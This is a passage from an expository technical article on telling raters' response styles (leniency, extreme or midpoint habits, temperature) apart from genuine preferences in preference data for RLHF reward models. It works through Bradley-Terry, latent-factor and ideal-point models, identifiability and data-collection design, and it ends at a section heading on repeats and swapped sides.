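# Separating annotators' response styles from their real preferences in latent-factor models of preference data

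## Response styles and latent positions in preference data

Preference data are records of judgments about the outputs of an AI system, usually a language model's answers to prompts. The raters may be paid annotators, ordinary users or other language models. Developers use these records to teach a model which answers people want, and researchers use them to study how people's preferences differ. Both groups face an old problem in survey research, which is that a rater's answers depend on the rater's habits with the answer form as well as on the content. Some raters favour the top and bottom of any scale, and others call most pairs a tie. Psychologists call such a habit a response style, meaning a tendency to favour certain answer categories whatever the content. Anyone who wants to place raters in a space of opinions has to separate style from opinion, because the two can produce much the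 same answers.

### From judgments to a reward model

The simplest judgment is a rating, a number on a scale for a single response. A label is coarser, such as accept/reject or helpful/not helpful. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. On some forms the rater also indicates how much better it is, and on some the rater can choose a tie. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Pairwise comparison remains the common format, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to its simplicity and its fit with probabilistic models of choice.

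Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train the language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single score, how good people would find the response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores.

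The second step needs a rule that connects choices to numbers, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) about 0.12. The inverse function turns a probability p back into the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and the unit of that scale is the logit. If response j has quality q_j and response k has quality q_k, then

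P(j preferred to k) = σ(q_j − q_k).

A response that is two logits better should win about 88 comparisons in 100. During training, the reward model supplies the two quality scores, and the developers adjust it to minimise −log σ(q_winner − q_loser) over all the recorded pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change them. The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties, but *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a generalised version that does.

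The formula has no term for the rater, so when two people disagree about a pair, the model treats their answers as two noisy readings of the same q_j − q_k. One could give each rater a temperature, which divides the difference before it enters σ. A temperature of 4 lowers the 0.88 above to 0.62, closer to chance. Raters can then differ in how erratically they choose, but the model still assumes that they all have the same preferences. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) object to this assumption of a universal preference. The research on annotators reviewed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also suggests that much of the variation in labels is structured, but differences of opinion are only one source of that structure.

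### Four habits in one rater's answers

A hypothetical rater thinks five responses deserve scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the scores this rater would give without any response style and with each of four response styles.

| Question | Habit | Resp. 1 | Resp. 2 | Resp. 3 | Resp. 4 | Resp. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 7 | None | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
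| Score from 1 to 7 | Extreme response style | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Score from 1 to 7 | Midpoint response style | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Score from 1 to 7 | Leniency | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| "Is it acceptable?" | None | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Is it acceptable?" | Acquiescence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Extreme response style is the habit of choosing the end categories more often than the content warrants, and midpoint response style is the habit of choosing the middle categories too often. In pairwise comparisons, the midpoint habit produces ties. For five responses with scores of 1 to 5, a rater who declares a tie whenever two responses are within two points of each other will tie seven of the ten pairs.

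Leniency is a rater's tendency to score the same responses higher on average than other raters do, and severity is the tendency to score them lower. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with or accept whatever is asked. If a form only asks whether a response is acceptable, leniency and acquiescence are hard to tell apart because both lead a rater to say yes. The question "Should this response be rejected?" distinguishes them, because a lenient rater says no and an acquiescent rater still says yes.

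One can picture a response style as a set of thresholds, the points on the rater's private scale of opinion where the answer moves from one category to the next. A lenient rater's thresholds are all low. A rater with the extreme habit has outer thresholds close to the middle, so even a mild opinion lands in an end category, while a rater with the midpoint habit has them far out. *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* reserves the term "response style" for a nonlinear mapping from opinion to scale, which would leave out a plain shift such as leniency. The wider usage is more practical here because a shift distorts an average just as a stretch distorts a spread.

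Some people who rate AI outputs also show these habits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI on seven-point scales. Most raters were about average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also showed signs of clustering scores in the middle of the scale.

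The easiest way to look for a habit is to count responses. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) used each participant's mean over 36 ratings as an index of acquiescence, and the share of 1s and 5s, the ends of the scale, as an index of extreme style. Applied to the table, the second index gives 0.8 for the extreme row and 0 for the row without a habit, as it should. But it also gives 0.2 for the lenient row, where the top response was capped at the scale's maximum. The first index can mislead too, because a high mean may only show that the participant liked the music. Dowling, Bolt and colleagues (2016) write in *Measurement and control of bias in patient reported outcomes* that the main drawback of counting extreme answers is that the index is hard to separate from the opinion the questionnaire is meant to measure.

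Response habits also create correlations between answers, which can mislead any method that infers opinions from those correlations. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, report a case from consumer research in which health consciousness and ethnocentrism correlated at 0.28 in the raw answers, although theory gives no reason to expect a link. After a correction for response styles, the correlation was 0.02. The correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, which does make sense, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. An analyst who inferred a shared attitude from the raw answers would have been measuring, in good part, how people fill in forms.

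### Where the idea comes from

The concept grew out of school examinations. Messick, in the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, traces it to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who in 1942 examined the tendency to answer "true" when in doubt on true-false tests. A student with that tendency gets true items right without knowing the answers, so false items distinguish good students from weak ones better than true items do. In 1946 Cronbach defined the general concept, then called a "response set," as a habit or temporary disposition that makes someone answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Douglas Jackson and Messick proposed the name "response style" in 1958 for the part that is stable and reflects the person. Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) make a similar distinction in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, attributing styles to the respondent and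 sets to the situation, as when job applicants adjust their answers to look better.

Two disputes of the period raised the same problem. Scales of authoritarian attitudes scored every item in the same direction, so anyone who tended to agree with statements got a high score. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, concluded that response bias was a major factor in those scales, but not in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a widely used personality questionnaire. Others disagreed about the MMPI. Its main dimensions came from factor analysis, which finds the few unobserved quantities that best reproduce the correlations among answers. Rotating the axes can change how these factors are interpreted without changing how well they fit the data. Messick (1987), in *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles*, recounts the claim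 that the MMPI's two major factors could be rotated so that they represented acquiescence and a wish to look good.

Some researchers doubted that response styles were real traits, and in 1965 Leonard Rorer called them a great myth. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, who focus on four styles (acquiescence, its opposite, extreme responding and midpoint responding), think later evidence may be enough to answer that objection. Studies found all four stable over a year, and acquiescence stable over four years. Stability makes a style easier to estimate but not easier to distinguish from an opinion, since opinions can be stable too.

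### Models that give each rater a position

A latent-factor model explains many judgments by a few unobserved quantities for each rater and each response. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, built one for the Twitter feature that later became Community Notes, in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. At the time some 7,500 raters had supplied about 160,000 ratings. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, analyse the same model with a noise term:

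r_ij = c + b_i + q_j + u_i v_j + e_ij.

Here r_ij is the rating that rater i gives to response j. The constant c is the overall favourability of ratings, b_i is the rater's leniency, and q_j is the response's quality, meaning the part of its reception that does not depend on who is rating. The rater's position is u_i and the response's leaning is v_j. Their product is positive when rater and response lie on the same side of zero and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Random noise is e_ij. The position u_i is called latent because it is not directly observed. We fit c, b_i, q_j, u_i and v_j together so that the predicted ratings come close to the real ones.

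Gamba and colleagues give an example with c and every b_i set to zero. Note A has quality 0.8 and leans left (v = −1), while note B has quality 0.6 and leans right (v = 1). A neutral reviewer (u = 0) rates them 0.8 and 0.6. A reviewer far to the right (u = 2) rates A at 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and B at 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. Community Notes discounts such differences by selecting notes on their estimated quality, q_j, whereas a personalised system would use u_i to give the second reviewer more notes like B.

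The same quantities fit into the Bradley-Terry formula. For rater i,

P(j preferred to k) = σ((q_j − q_k) + u_i (v_j − v_k)).

Both c and b_i drop out because a lenient rater is equally lenient to both responses. The rating equation has a term for leniency but none for other response habits. For a given rater, only u_i v_j can widen or narrow the gaps between responses' ratings, so an extreme response style tends to be absorbed into the rater's estimated position, u_i, at least when quality and leaning are correlated. Even b_i and u_i can't be reliably separated, since Gamba and colleagues prove that different combinations of leniency, quality, position and leaning can produce identical ratings.

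In the factor model a rater with a positive u_i gains from every further step in the response's direction. That is a poor description of many tastes. Someone may want a fairly detailed answer and dislike a very detailed one. The ideal-point model, also known as the unfolding model, handles this by giving the rater a favourite spot. Chen and colleagues take it from the psychologist Clyde Coombs and use it for reward modelling. The rater prefers whichever response is closer, and with squared distance in one dimension and a logistic curve the rule reads

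P(j preferred to k) = σ((u_i − v_k)² − (u_i − v_j)²).

In the squared-distance model, a rater at u = 1 who compares responses at v = 1 and v = 3 chooses the nearer one with probability σ(4), about 0.98. In the factor model with equal qualities, the same rater would choose the farther one with probability σ(2), about 0.88. The two models are still closely related, because −(u_i − v_j)² expands to −u_i² − v_j² + 2u_i v_j, which is the sum of a rater term, a response term and a product term. If the squared-distance model were used to predict ratings, a rater far from the centre would have a large negative rater term and would look severe only because of their position.

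Chen and colleagues represent each person's position as a point in many dimensions, a weighted mix of a few prototype points that the whole population shares. Their model can therefore place a new person from a handful of comparisons, but everything in those comparisons, including the person's response habits, affects the placement.

### Differential item functioning, and what a mistake costs

Raters can also read particular content differently. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when raters or groups at the same latent level answer a particular item differently. If two groups agree on four of the five responses in the table, but one group marks down the fifth because it takes a joke in it for an insult, the fifth response shows DIF. DIF changes only a column or two, while a response style changes the whole row, whatever the responses contain. Seitz and colleagues model this in questionnaires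 by giving a style the same pattern of weights on every item. However, Dowling and colleagues warn that items may appear to show DIF when the groups differ only in how they use the scale.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that personalisation may be appropriate when annotators disagree because their values differ, but that when they understand the question differently, the question should be improved. They add that developers should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising to them.

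If a developer mistakes a response style for a viewpoint, the system can end up serving preferences that nobody holds. The rater who wrote 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 had moderate opinions but gets a position far from the centre, so a personalised reward model starts to score strongly slanted answers higher for that person. A pluralistic model, which tries to represent several groups at once, may also reserve a group for people who share only a way of using the scale.

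The opposite mistake, treating a real preference as a response style, is harder to notice afterwards. Suppose all five responses take for granted a custom that one community finds offensive, and raters from that community mark all five down. A correction for severity raises their scores because their averages are low. This removes the minority's objection from the data, which then show broad agreement.

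Decisions about which annotators to trust can change results substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistency differs from a response style, but the more inconsistent annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. A filter meant to remove noise would therefore also remove many of the people who saw less harm. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

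## Why the same answers fit a habit or a preference

Collecting more judgments reduces the effect of noise, but it can't distinguish a habit from a viewpoint when the two predict exactly the same answers. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Leniency, position, temperature and even the quality of the responses can all be unidentifiable. To show that one of them is unidentifiable, we look for a change in it that a change in some other quantity cancels exactly.

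### Leniency and position in ratings

In the factor model, rater i gives response j the rating c + b_i + q_j + u_i v_j, where b_i is the rater's leniency, q_j is the response's quality, u_i is the rater's position and v_j is the response's leaning. Suppose c and the qualities are zero, and three responses have leanings of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A rater with position 2 and leniency 0 rates them 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. If the leanings are instead −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the rater's leniency is 2, the ratings are the same. In the first description, the rater has no habit and likes the side these responses take, while in the second, the responses hardly take a side and the rater is generous to everything.

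We can do the same for all raters at once by subtracting h from every leaning and adding h u_i to each rater's leniency. No rating changes, because u_i(v_j − h) + h u_i = u_i v_j. With h = 1, a rater at u = −2 becomes 2 points more severe, and the leniency of a rater at u = 0 does not change.

The simplest correction for severity, which subtracts each rater's average rating, can therefore remove real preferences. That average equals b_i + u_i v̄, where v̄ is the mean leaning of the batch, plus terms that every rater shares. In the batch above, the correction takes 2 points from the rater at u = 2 and gives 2 points to a rater at u = −2, although neither has a habit of any kind. The two still disagree afterwards about whether the third response beats the first, but the correction has removed their disagreement about the batch as a whole.

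Gamba and colleagues prove that five changes, alone or combined, are the only ones that leave every predicted rating as it was.

| Change | What cancels it | What becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract h from every leaning | Add h u_i to each b_i | How much of a high average is leniency |
| Subtract g from every position | Add g v_j to each q_j | Which rater is neutral and which response is better |
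| Multiply every position by z | Divide every leaning by z | The unit of position and, if z is negative, which side is which |
| Add a constant to every leniency | Subtract it from c | What counts as average leniency |
| Add a constant to every quality | Subtract it from c | What counts as average quality |

An analyst who shifts both leanings and positions must also subtract gh from c.

Of the five, only the shift in positions can change the order of the responses' qualities. A platform that only needs to rank responses can therefore ignore the confusion between leniency and position, but it matters to anyone who wants to describe the raters. Pairwise comparisons help a little because they remove b_i, so a shift in leanings can no longer be confused with a change in leniency. They still can't reveal a shift in positions, because (q_j − q_k) + g(v_j − v_k) + (u_i − g)(v_j − v_k) equals (q_j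 − q_k) + u_i(v_j − v_k).

### The neutral point and the order of quality

In Gamba and colleagues' earlier example, note A has quality 0.8 and leaning −1, note B has quality 0.6 and leaning 1, and the reviewers sit at −0.5, 0 and 2. If we subtract 1 from each reviewer's position and add each note's leaning to its quality, the reviewers move to −1.5, −1 and 1. A's quality becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.20 and B's becomes 0.6 + 1 = 1.60, so B is now the better note. All the ratings stay the same. For example, the reviewer on the far right still rates A at −0.20 − 1 = −1.20 and B at 1.60 + 1 = 2.60.

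A neutral reviewer's ratings would show the true order, but nobody can tell from the ratings who is neutral. A shift of just over 0.1 is enough to reverse the order of these two notes, and any two notes with different leanings will switch order under some shift. Gamba and colleagues conclude that no method that uses ratings alone can guarantee the right order.

Software still returns a single answer, because it adds a penalty for large estimates, a practice known as regularisation. The common L2 version penalises the sum of their squares. The penalty on positions is smallest when the positions average zero, which would make the average reviewer neutral. The penalty on qualities resists this, because moving the neutral point adds g v_j to each quality. Under simplifying conditions (no leniency, no noise, and qualities and leanings that average zero and are uncorrelated), Gamba and colleagues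 show that the compromise is

g = ū / (1 + κρV / z²).

Here ū is the reviewers' mean position, κ is the weight of the quality penalty relative to the position penalty, ρ is the number of responses per reviewer, V is the mean squared leaning, and z is the scale factor from the table, which the penalty also determines. The denominator is always greater than 1, so the neutral point lies between the true zero and the average reviewer. In the example, the mean position is 0.5 and equal penalties put the neutral point at about 0.263. The estimated qualities are 0.537 for A and 0.863 for B, which is the wrong order.

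The penalty weights determine whose view the model treats as neutral. In a simulation with 101 reviewers, 100 notes and a mean reviewer position of 2, raising κ from 0.1 to 10 moved the estimated neutral point from 1.69 to 0.04. However, a high κ also shrinks all the quality estimates towards zero, and it leads to the true zero only if quality and leaning are uncorrelated. With equal penalties, the ten notes that the model ranked highest had about 21 percent less true quality than the best ten when the reviewers' mean position was 2 or −2, and under 1 percent less when the pool was balanced. The ratings had to be synthetic because nobody knows the true qualities behind real ones.

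Removing raters also moves the neutral point. Dropping the reviewer at 2 for giving extreme ratings lowers the mean position from 0.5 to −0.25, and the penalty then pulls the neutral point to the left of zero. As a result, A's estimated lead over B exceeds its true lead. Filtering out raters who share a habit can therefore change the ranking of responses if those raters are mostly on one side.

Information from outside the ratings can set the neutral point. Gamba and colleagues suggest using notes that experts have labelled, which would make the experts' perspective the neutral one, or using signs of quality such as whether a note cites sources.

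### Strong preferences and decisive answers

Leniency shifts a rater's scores, whereas an extreme response style stretches them. Suppose the better responses in a batch also lean right, so that q_j = v_j. A neutral rater with no response style gives each response the score v_j. A neutral rater who doubles every difference gives 2v_j, which equals q_j + 1 × v_j, the score from a rater at u = 1 with no response style. The two explanations can be distinguished if the batch contains responses with the same leaning but different quality, because stretching widens the gap between their scores and a position on the left or right doesn't. This test only works if raters agree about quality.

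In pairwise comparisons, the counterpart of stretching is a low temperature. Suppose a rater cares about accuracy and brevity with weights of 2 and 1. Response j scores 0.5 higher than the other response on accuracy and 0.2 lower on brevity, so its advantage is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. At a temperature of 1, the rater chooses it with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69. With weights of 4 and 2 and a temperature of 2, the advantage is 1.6, but dividing it by the temperature gives 0.8 again, so the probability is the same. In general, weights w at temperature t and weights cw at temperature ct give the same probability for every pair, so only the ratio w/t is identifiable.

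Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, deal with this by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The rater above then has weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a temperature of 1/3. Shen and colleagues use a person's weights to blend several specialised language models into one for that person. The constraint works for this purpose because a blend depends only on the proportions of the weights.

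The constraint doesn't measure how much a person cares. Suppose a second rater's log-odds are always a quarter of the first rater's, so that the same pair gives log-odds of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55. If the weights must sum to 1, the second rater has the same tastes as the first but a temperature of 4/3, which makes them an erratic judge. If we fix everyone's temperature at 1, the second rater is just as careful as the first but cares a quarter as much. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't show which description is right. The choice of convention matters when a developer adds up preferences across people, because the second convention gives the first rater four times as much influence as the second rater.

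Even the relative sizes of the weights can be estimated only from suitable pairs of responses. If the more accurate response is always briefer too, and leads by the same amount x on both, its advantage is x(w_1 + w_2), which is just x when the weights sum to 1. We can then estimate the temperature from the choices, but not the trade-off. Shen and colleagues prove the general version, that comparisons carry no direct information about directions in the space of weights that the contrasts between responses never cover. They used 29 reward dimensions for summaries of radiology reports, and ten comparisons can cover at most ten directions, so estimates in the remaining directions depend on the prior. After ten comparisons, their 90 percent intervals contained the true value of w/t, the identifiable ratio, rather than of w itself, 88.9 percent of the time, averaged over three tasks. That is less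 reassuring than it looks, because the simulation drew its raters from the same prior.

The same problem arises when a model estimates how much people disagree about each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a mean reward and a spread around it. If two responses have means of 1 and 0 and both have a spread of 1, people prefer the first about 76 percent of the time. The percentage is the same if the means are 3 and 0 and both spreads are 3.

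Fang and colleagues prove that two absolute judgments per response are enough to determine both the mean and the spread. Suppose the cut-off for "acceptable" is 0 and the cut-off for "excellent" is 2. If 84 percent of judgments put a response above the lower cut-off and 50 percent put it above the upper one, the mean must be 2 and the spread about 2. But this assumes that everyone uses the same cut-offs, and lenient and severe raters use different ones. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so they recovered those judges' scale.

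People can differ in decisiveness even when a task has a known right answer and doesn't depend on their preferences. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap between the bars, so strength of preference played no part. For each extra step in the gap, the log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive, a sixfold difference.

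Response times gave some information about the size of the gap that the choices didn't. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Xing estimates that a single response time carries 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, against 0.0001 bits for the choice. Identifying one of four possible sizes takes up to 2 bits, so one response time is still a weak clue. Some people are also slow whatever the gap, and results from judging angles may not carry over to judging a chatbot's answers.

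### Extreme raters and decisive moderates

The ideal-point model has its own version of this confusion. We can add a steepness s to it, the inverse of the temperature, to describe how sharply the rater chooses. With squared distances, the logit for choosing j over k is

s[(u − v_k)² − (u − v_j)²].

When we multiply this out, the u² terms cancel and leave s[2u(v_j − v_k) − (v_j² − v_k²)]. The difference of squares equals (v_j − v_k)(v_j + v_k), and v_j + v_k is twice the midpoint m between the two responses. The logit is therefore

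2s(v_j − v_k)(u − m).

If the midpoint is zero, only the product su matters. A rater with s = 0.5 and u = 3 and a rater with s = 1.5 and u = 1 both have a product of 1.5. The table shows how often each would choose the right-hand response when the two responses are 0.5 apart.

| Midpoint of the pair | Extreme, loose chooser (u = 3, s = 0.5) | Moderate, sharp chooser (u = 1, s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
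| 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 38% | 1% |

If a developer always pairs a left-leaning response with its mirror image on the right, every pair has a midpoint of zero, and the developer can't tell the sharp moderate from the loose extremist, however many pairs each one judges. A model that uses the same decisiveness for everyone will place the moderate too far out or the extremist too close to the centre.

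In theory, any two different midpoints are enough to separate s from u, because dividing the logit by 2(v_j − v_k) gives s(u − m), a straight line in m with slope −s that crosses zero at the rater's position. In practice, the midpoints need to be well spread. At a midpoint of 0.1, the two raters choose the right-hand response 81.0 and 79.4 percent of the time, and it would take roughly 2,500 answers for that difference to reach two standard errors. At a midpoint of 2, a handful of answers would be enough. Midpoints on both sides of the rater's position are best, because the rater then switches from preferring the right-hand response to preferring the left-hand one, and that switch locates u even if the logistic curve is slightly wrong. For the rater at u = 3, this requires some responses beyond 3, which an ordinary dataset may not contain.

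So far we have assumed that the responses' leanings are known and that nothing else distinguishes the responses. If the model has to estimate the leanings too, we can multiply all positions and leanings by c and divide s by c², or add the same constant to all positions and leanings, without changing any choice. A rater is then extreme only relative to the responses in the dataset.

Differences in quality can also move the point where the rater switches. Suppose the right-hand response in every pair is better by 1.5 logits. The sharp moderate then switches at a midpoint of 2 instead of 1 and appears more extreme than they are. Gamba and colleagues tested the reverse mismatch by fitting the ordinary factor model to simulated ratings that combined quality with squared distance. Even with a balanced pool of reviewers, the model's top ten notes fell about 14 percent short of the best possible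 quality.

### Value, attention and defaults

Temperature can vary from pair to pair as well as from person to person. A subtle error in a long proof is harder to spot than a rude reply, even if it matters more. Xing models this by writing the logit of a choice as

default + attention × value gap.

The value gap is the difference in value the rater would see between the responses after careful thought. Attention is a multiplier that falls towards zero when this difference is hard to notice. The default is a pull towards one response for reasons unrelated to its value, such as a liking for a familiar format.

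Suppose raters choose response j over response k 73 percent of the time, which is a logit of 1. The value gap could be 2, with attention of 0.5 and no default, or 0.5, with attention of 2 and no default. With attention of 1 and a default of 2 in favour of j, the gap could even be −1, which would make k the better response. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice probabilities in a dataset. If we rule out defaults, the majority choice in each pair must be the better response, but the choices still don't determine the sizes of the gaps.

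A Bradley-Terry model can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Xing's counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. In one version, raters prefer A to B and A to C 60 percent of the time, but they prefer B to C 88 percent of the time because C's flaw stands out next to B. Fitted to equal numbers of each pair, the model gives B a score of about 1.11 and A about 0.98, with C at zero. It ranks B above A because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

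This particular failure can be detected in the data. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logits around a loop must sum to zero, since (q_A − q_B) + (q_B − q_C) + (q_C − q_A) = 0, but in the example they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the logits, compared with about 2.5 percent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is statistically significant but small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause, because the votes also mix many people and prompts.

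Some confounds pass the loop test. If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the qualities. If all raters give a confident tone the same bonus, the bonus depends only on the response, so it becomes part of q_j. We therefore can't distinguish a habit that everyone shares from quality in these data, though a habit that only some raters have can at least show up as a difference between them.

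Low attention also means that more labels are needed to learn which of two responses is better. Suppose we know the level of attention, there are no defaults, and we accept at most a 5 percent chance of error. Xing's lower bound is four answers when attention times the value gap is 1, and 325 when it is 0.1. A near-even vote may mean that two responses are about equally good or that the raters missed what separates them.

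### Pooled comparisons and types of rater

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, or contain only one choice per person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show how much this hides. Suppose half the raters are at u = 2, half are at u = −2, and all responses have equal quality. For any pair, half the population chooses j over k with probability σ(x) and the other half with probability σ(−x), where x is 2(v_j − v_k), so the average is always 0.5. A population split evenly between u = 5 and u = −5 gives the same result, as does one in which nobody cares about the responses.

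Pooled data don't even determine the average strength of preference for a single pair. If every rater prefers j to k by 0.4 logits, about 60 percent of choices go to j. The share is also about 60 percent if seven raters in ten choose j 85 percent of the time and the other three choose it 1 percent of the time, but the average preference is then 0.16 logits in favour of k. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

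Offering three responses at once helps to tell indifferent raters from divided ones. If the responses are equally good and lean 1, 0 and −1, raters who don't care about the lean choose each a third of the time. In the population split between u = 2 and u = −2, each end response gets 44 percent of the choices and the middle one gets 12 percent, because it is hardly anyone's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires an unlimited number of people, responses that vary in every relevant direction, and no link between a person's tastes and the responses they see. It also assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

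The test used simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice. The best model trained on choices between two options predicted the preferences of the two opposed types with 52 and 55 percent accuracy, barely better than chance. Training on choices among three options raised accuracy to 58 percent for both types. This was still far below the 76 and 77 percent reached by models given each person's type and plenty of data. For the third type, accuracy fell slightly, from 65 percent with two options to 63 percent with three.

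Collecting many varied pairs from each rater also works, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features in the reward model. Both methods recover the distribution of w/t, which combines taste (w) with temperature (t), so two groups with the same tastes but different decisiveness would come out as two types.

A 50-50 split can also arise because raters who see no difference must still pick a side. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split in anonymous forced choices is compatible with pure noise, a lasting division between two camps, or a population of hidden ties. Letting raters abstain or declare a tie measures the ties directly, and asking the same person twice measures the lasting division.

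With the two camps at u = 2 and u = −2 and a pair whose leanings differ by 1, each person chooses their side's response with probability 0.88. Two different people disagree half the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 21 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these rates, here 29 percentage points, is half the variance in people's underlying preferences, on a scale where always choosing j counts as 1 and always choosing k counts as −1. If the split were pure noise, both rates would be 50 percent and the difference would be zero.

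Repeating the same comparisons separates lasting patterns in raters' answers from temporary ones, but response styles also last. If half the raters always picked the longer answer and half the shorter, they would give the same answers each time and look like two groups with firm opinions. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all persistent disagreement is meaningful pluralism.

### Information that separates the explanations

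A different kind of judgment or a fact from outside the data can resolve most of these confounds, but most of these remedies also require an assumption.

| Explanations that fit the same answers | Information that separates them | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A lenient rater, or one who likes the side that the responses take | Ratings of responses known to have no leaning | Someone can say which responses are neutral |
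| A better response, or one that suits the average rater | A rater known to be neutral, or outside measures of quality for responses with different leanings | The outside standard is itself neutral |
| A stretched scale, or a position far from the centre | Responses with equal leaning and different quality | Raters agree about quality |
| Strong preferences, or a low temperature | Response times, or judgments against fixed cut-offs | Speed reflects the size of the gap, or raters share the cut-offs |
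| An extreme rater who chooses loosely, or a moderate who chooses sharply | Pairs with midpoints on both sides of the rater's position | Leanings are known and quality is equal or known |
| A small value gap, low attention, or a default that offsets the gap | Pairs with known value gaps of several sizes | Attention and defaults are the same on the known pairs as on the rest |
| Noise, a lasting split, or hidden ties | Repeated questions to the same rater, and an option to abstain | Raters answer afresh each time |
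| Opposed types of rater, or general indifference | Choices among three responses, or many varied pairs per rater | Tastes don't affect which responses a person sees |

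## Collecting judgments that can reveal a rater's habits

Before the first rater starts work, developers need to plan how to collect most of the data that separates habits from preferences. They can refit a model at any time, but they can't go back to last year's annotators and ask them to repeat a comparison or judge it with the responses in reverse order. Each added check also uses judgments that could have gone to new responses, so it matters how much the check reveals.

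### Overlap between raters

We can compare two raters' severity only if they have judged some of the same responses or a chain of other raters connects them. Suppose Ana and Ben rate one batch of responses, Carla and Dev rate another, and the scores from Ana and Ben average a point higher. We can't tell from these scores whether Ana and Ben are more lenient or their batch is better, because adding a point to their leniency terms b_i and subtracting a point from the quality q_j of every response in their batch leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per output, but they warn that this isn't enough if some groups of raters never score each other's items.

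A single shared response would connect the groups, but comparisons between them would be imprecise. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the estimated difference between two raters has a standard error of 1.4 points after one shared response and 0.3 after twenty. Twenty shared responses are 7 percent of a rater's work if each rater judges 300. Having three people judge every response reduces coverage far more, since 3,000 judgments then cover 1,000 responses instead of 3,000.

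In the OpenAI summary ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed, many summaries had scores from only one person. The raters were still connected, because most scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on, and 371 summaries had scores from at least two people. But the data couldn't support a model with an extra term for each summarising system.

If raters stretch the scale as well as shift it, they need to score more items in common. Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, which political scientists use when survey respondents place parties from left to right, estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater. Swatton (2023), in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*, proves that the method needs at least three parties. Two are too few because a straight line passes through any two points. If Ana scores two responses 2 and 4 and Ben scores them 3 and 7, then doubling Ana's scores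 and subtracting 1 gives Ben's, but some such rule would exist whatever scores Ben gave. A third response tests the rule, because if Ana scores it 3, Ben should score it 5. Swatton adds that a common software package returns positions even with two parties, and that these positions are meaningless.

### Repeats and swapped sides

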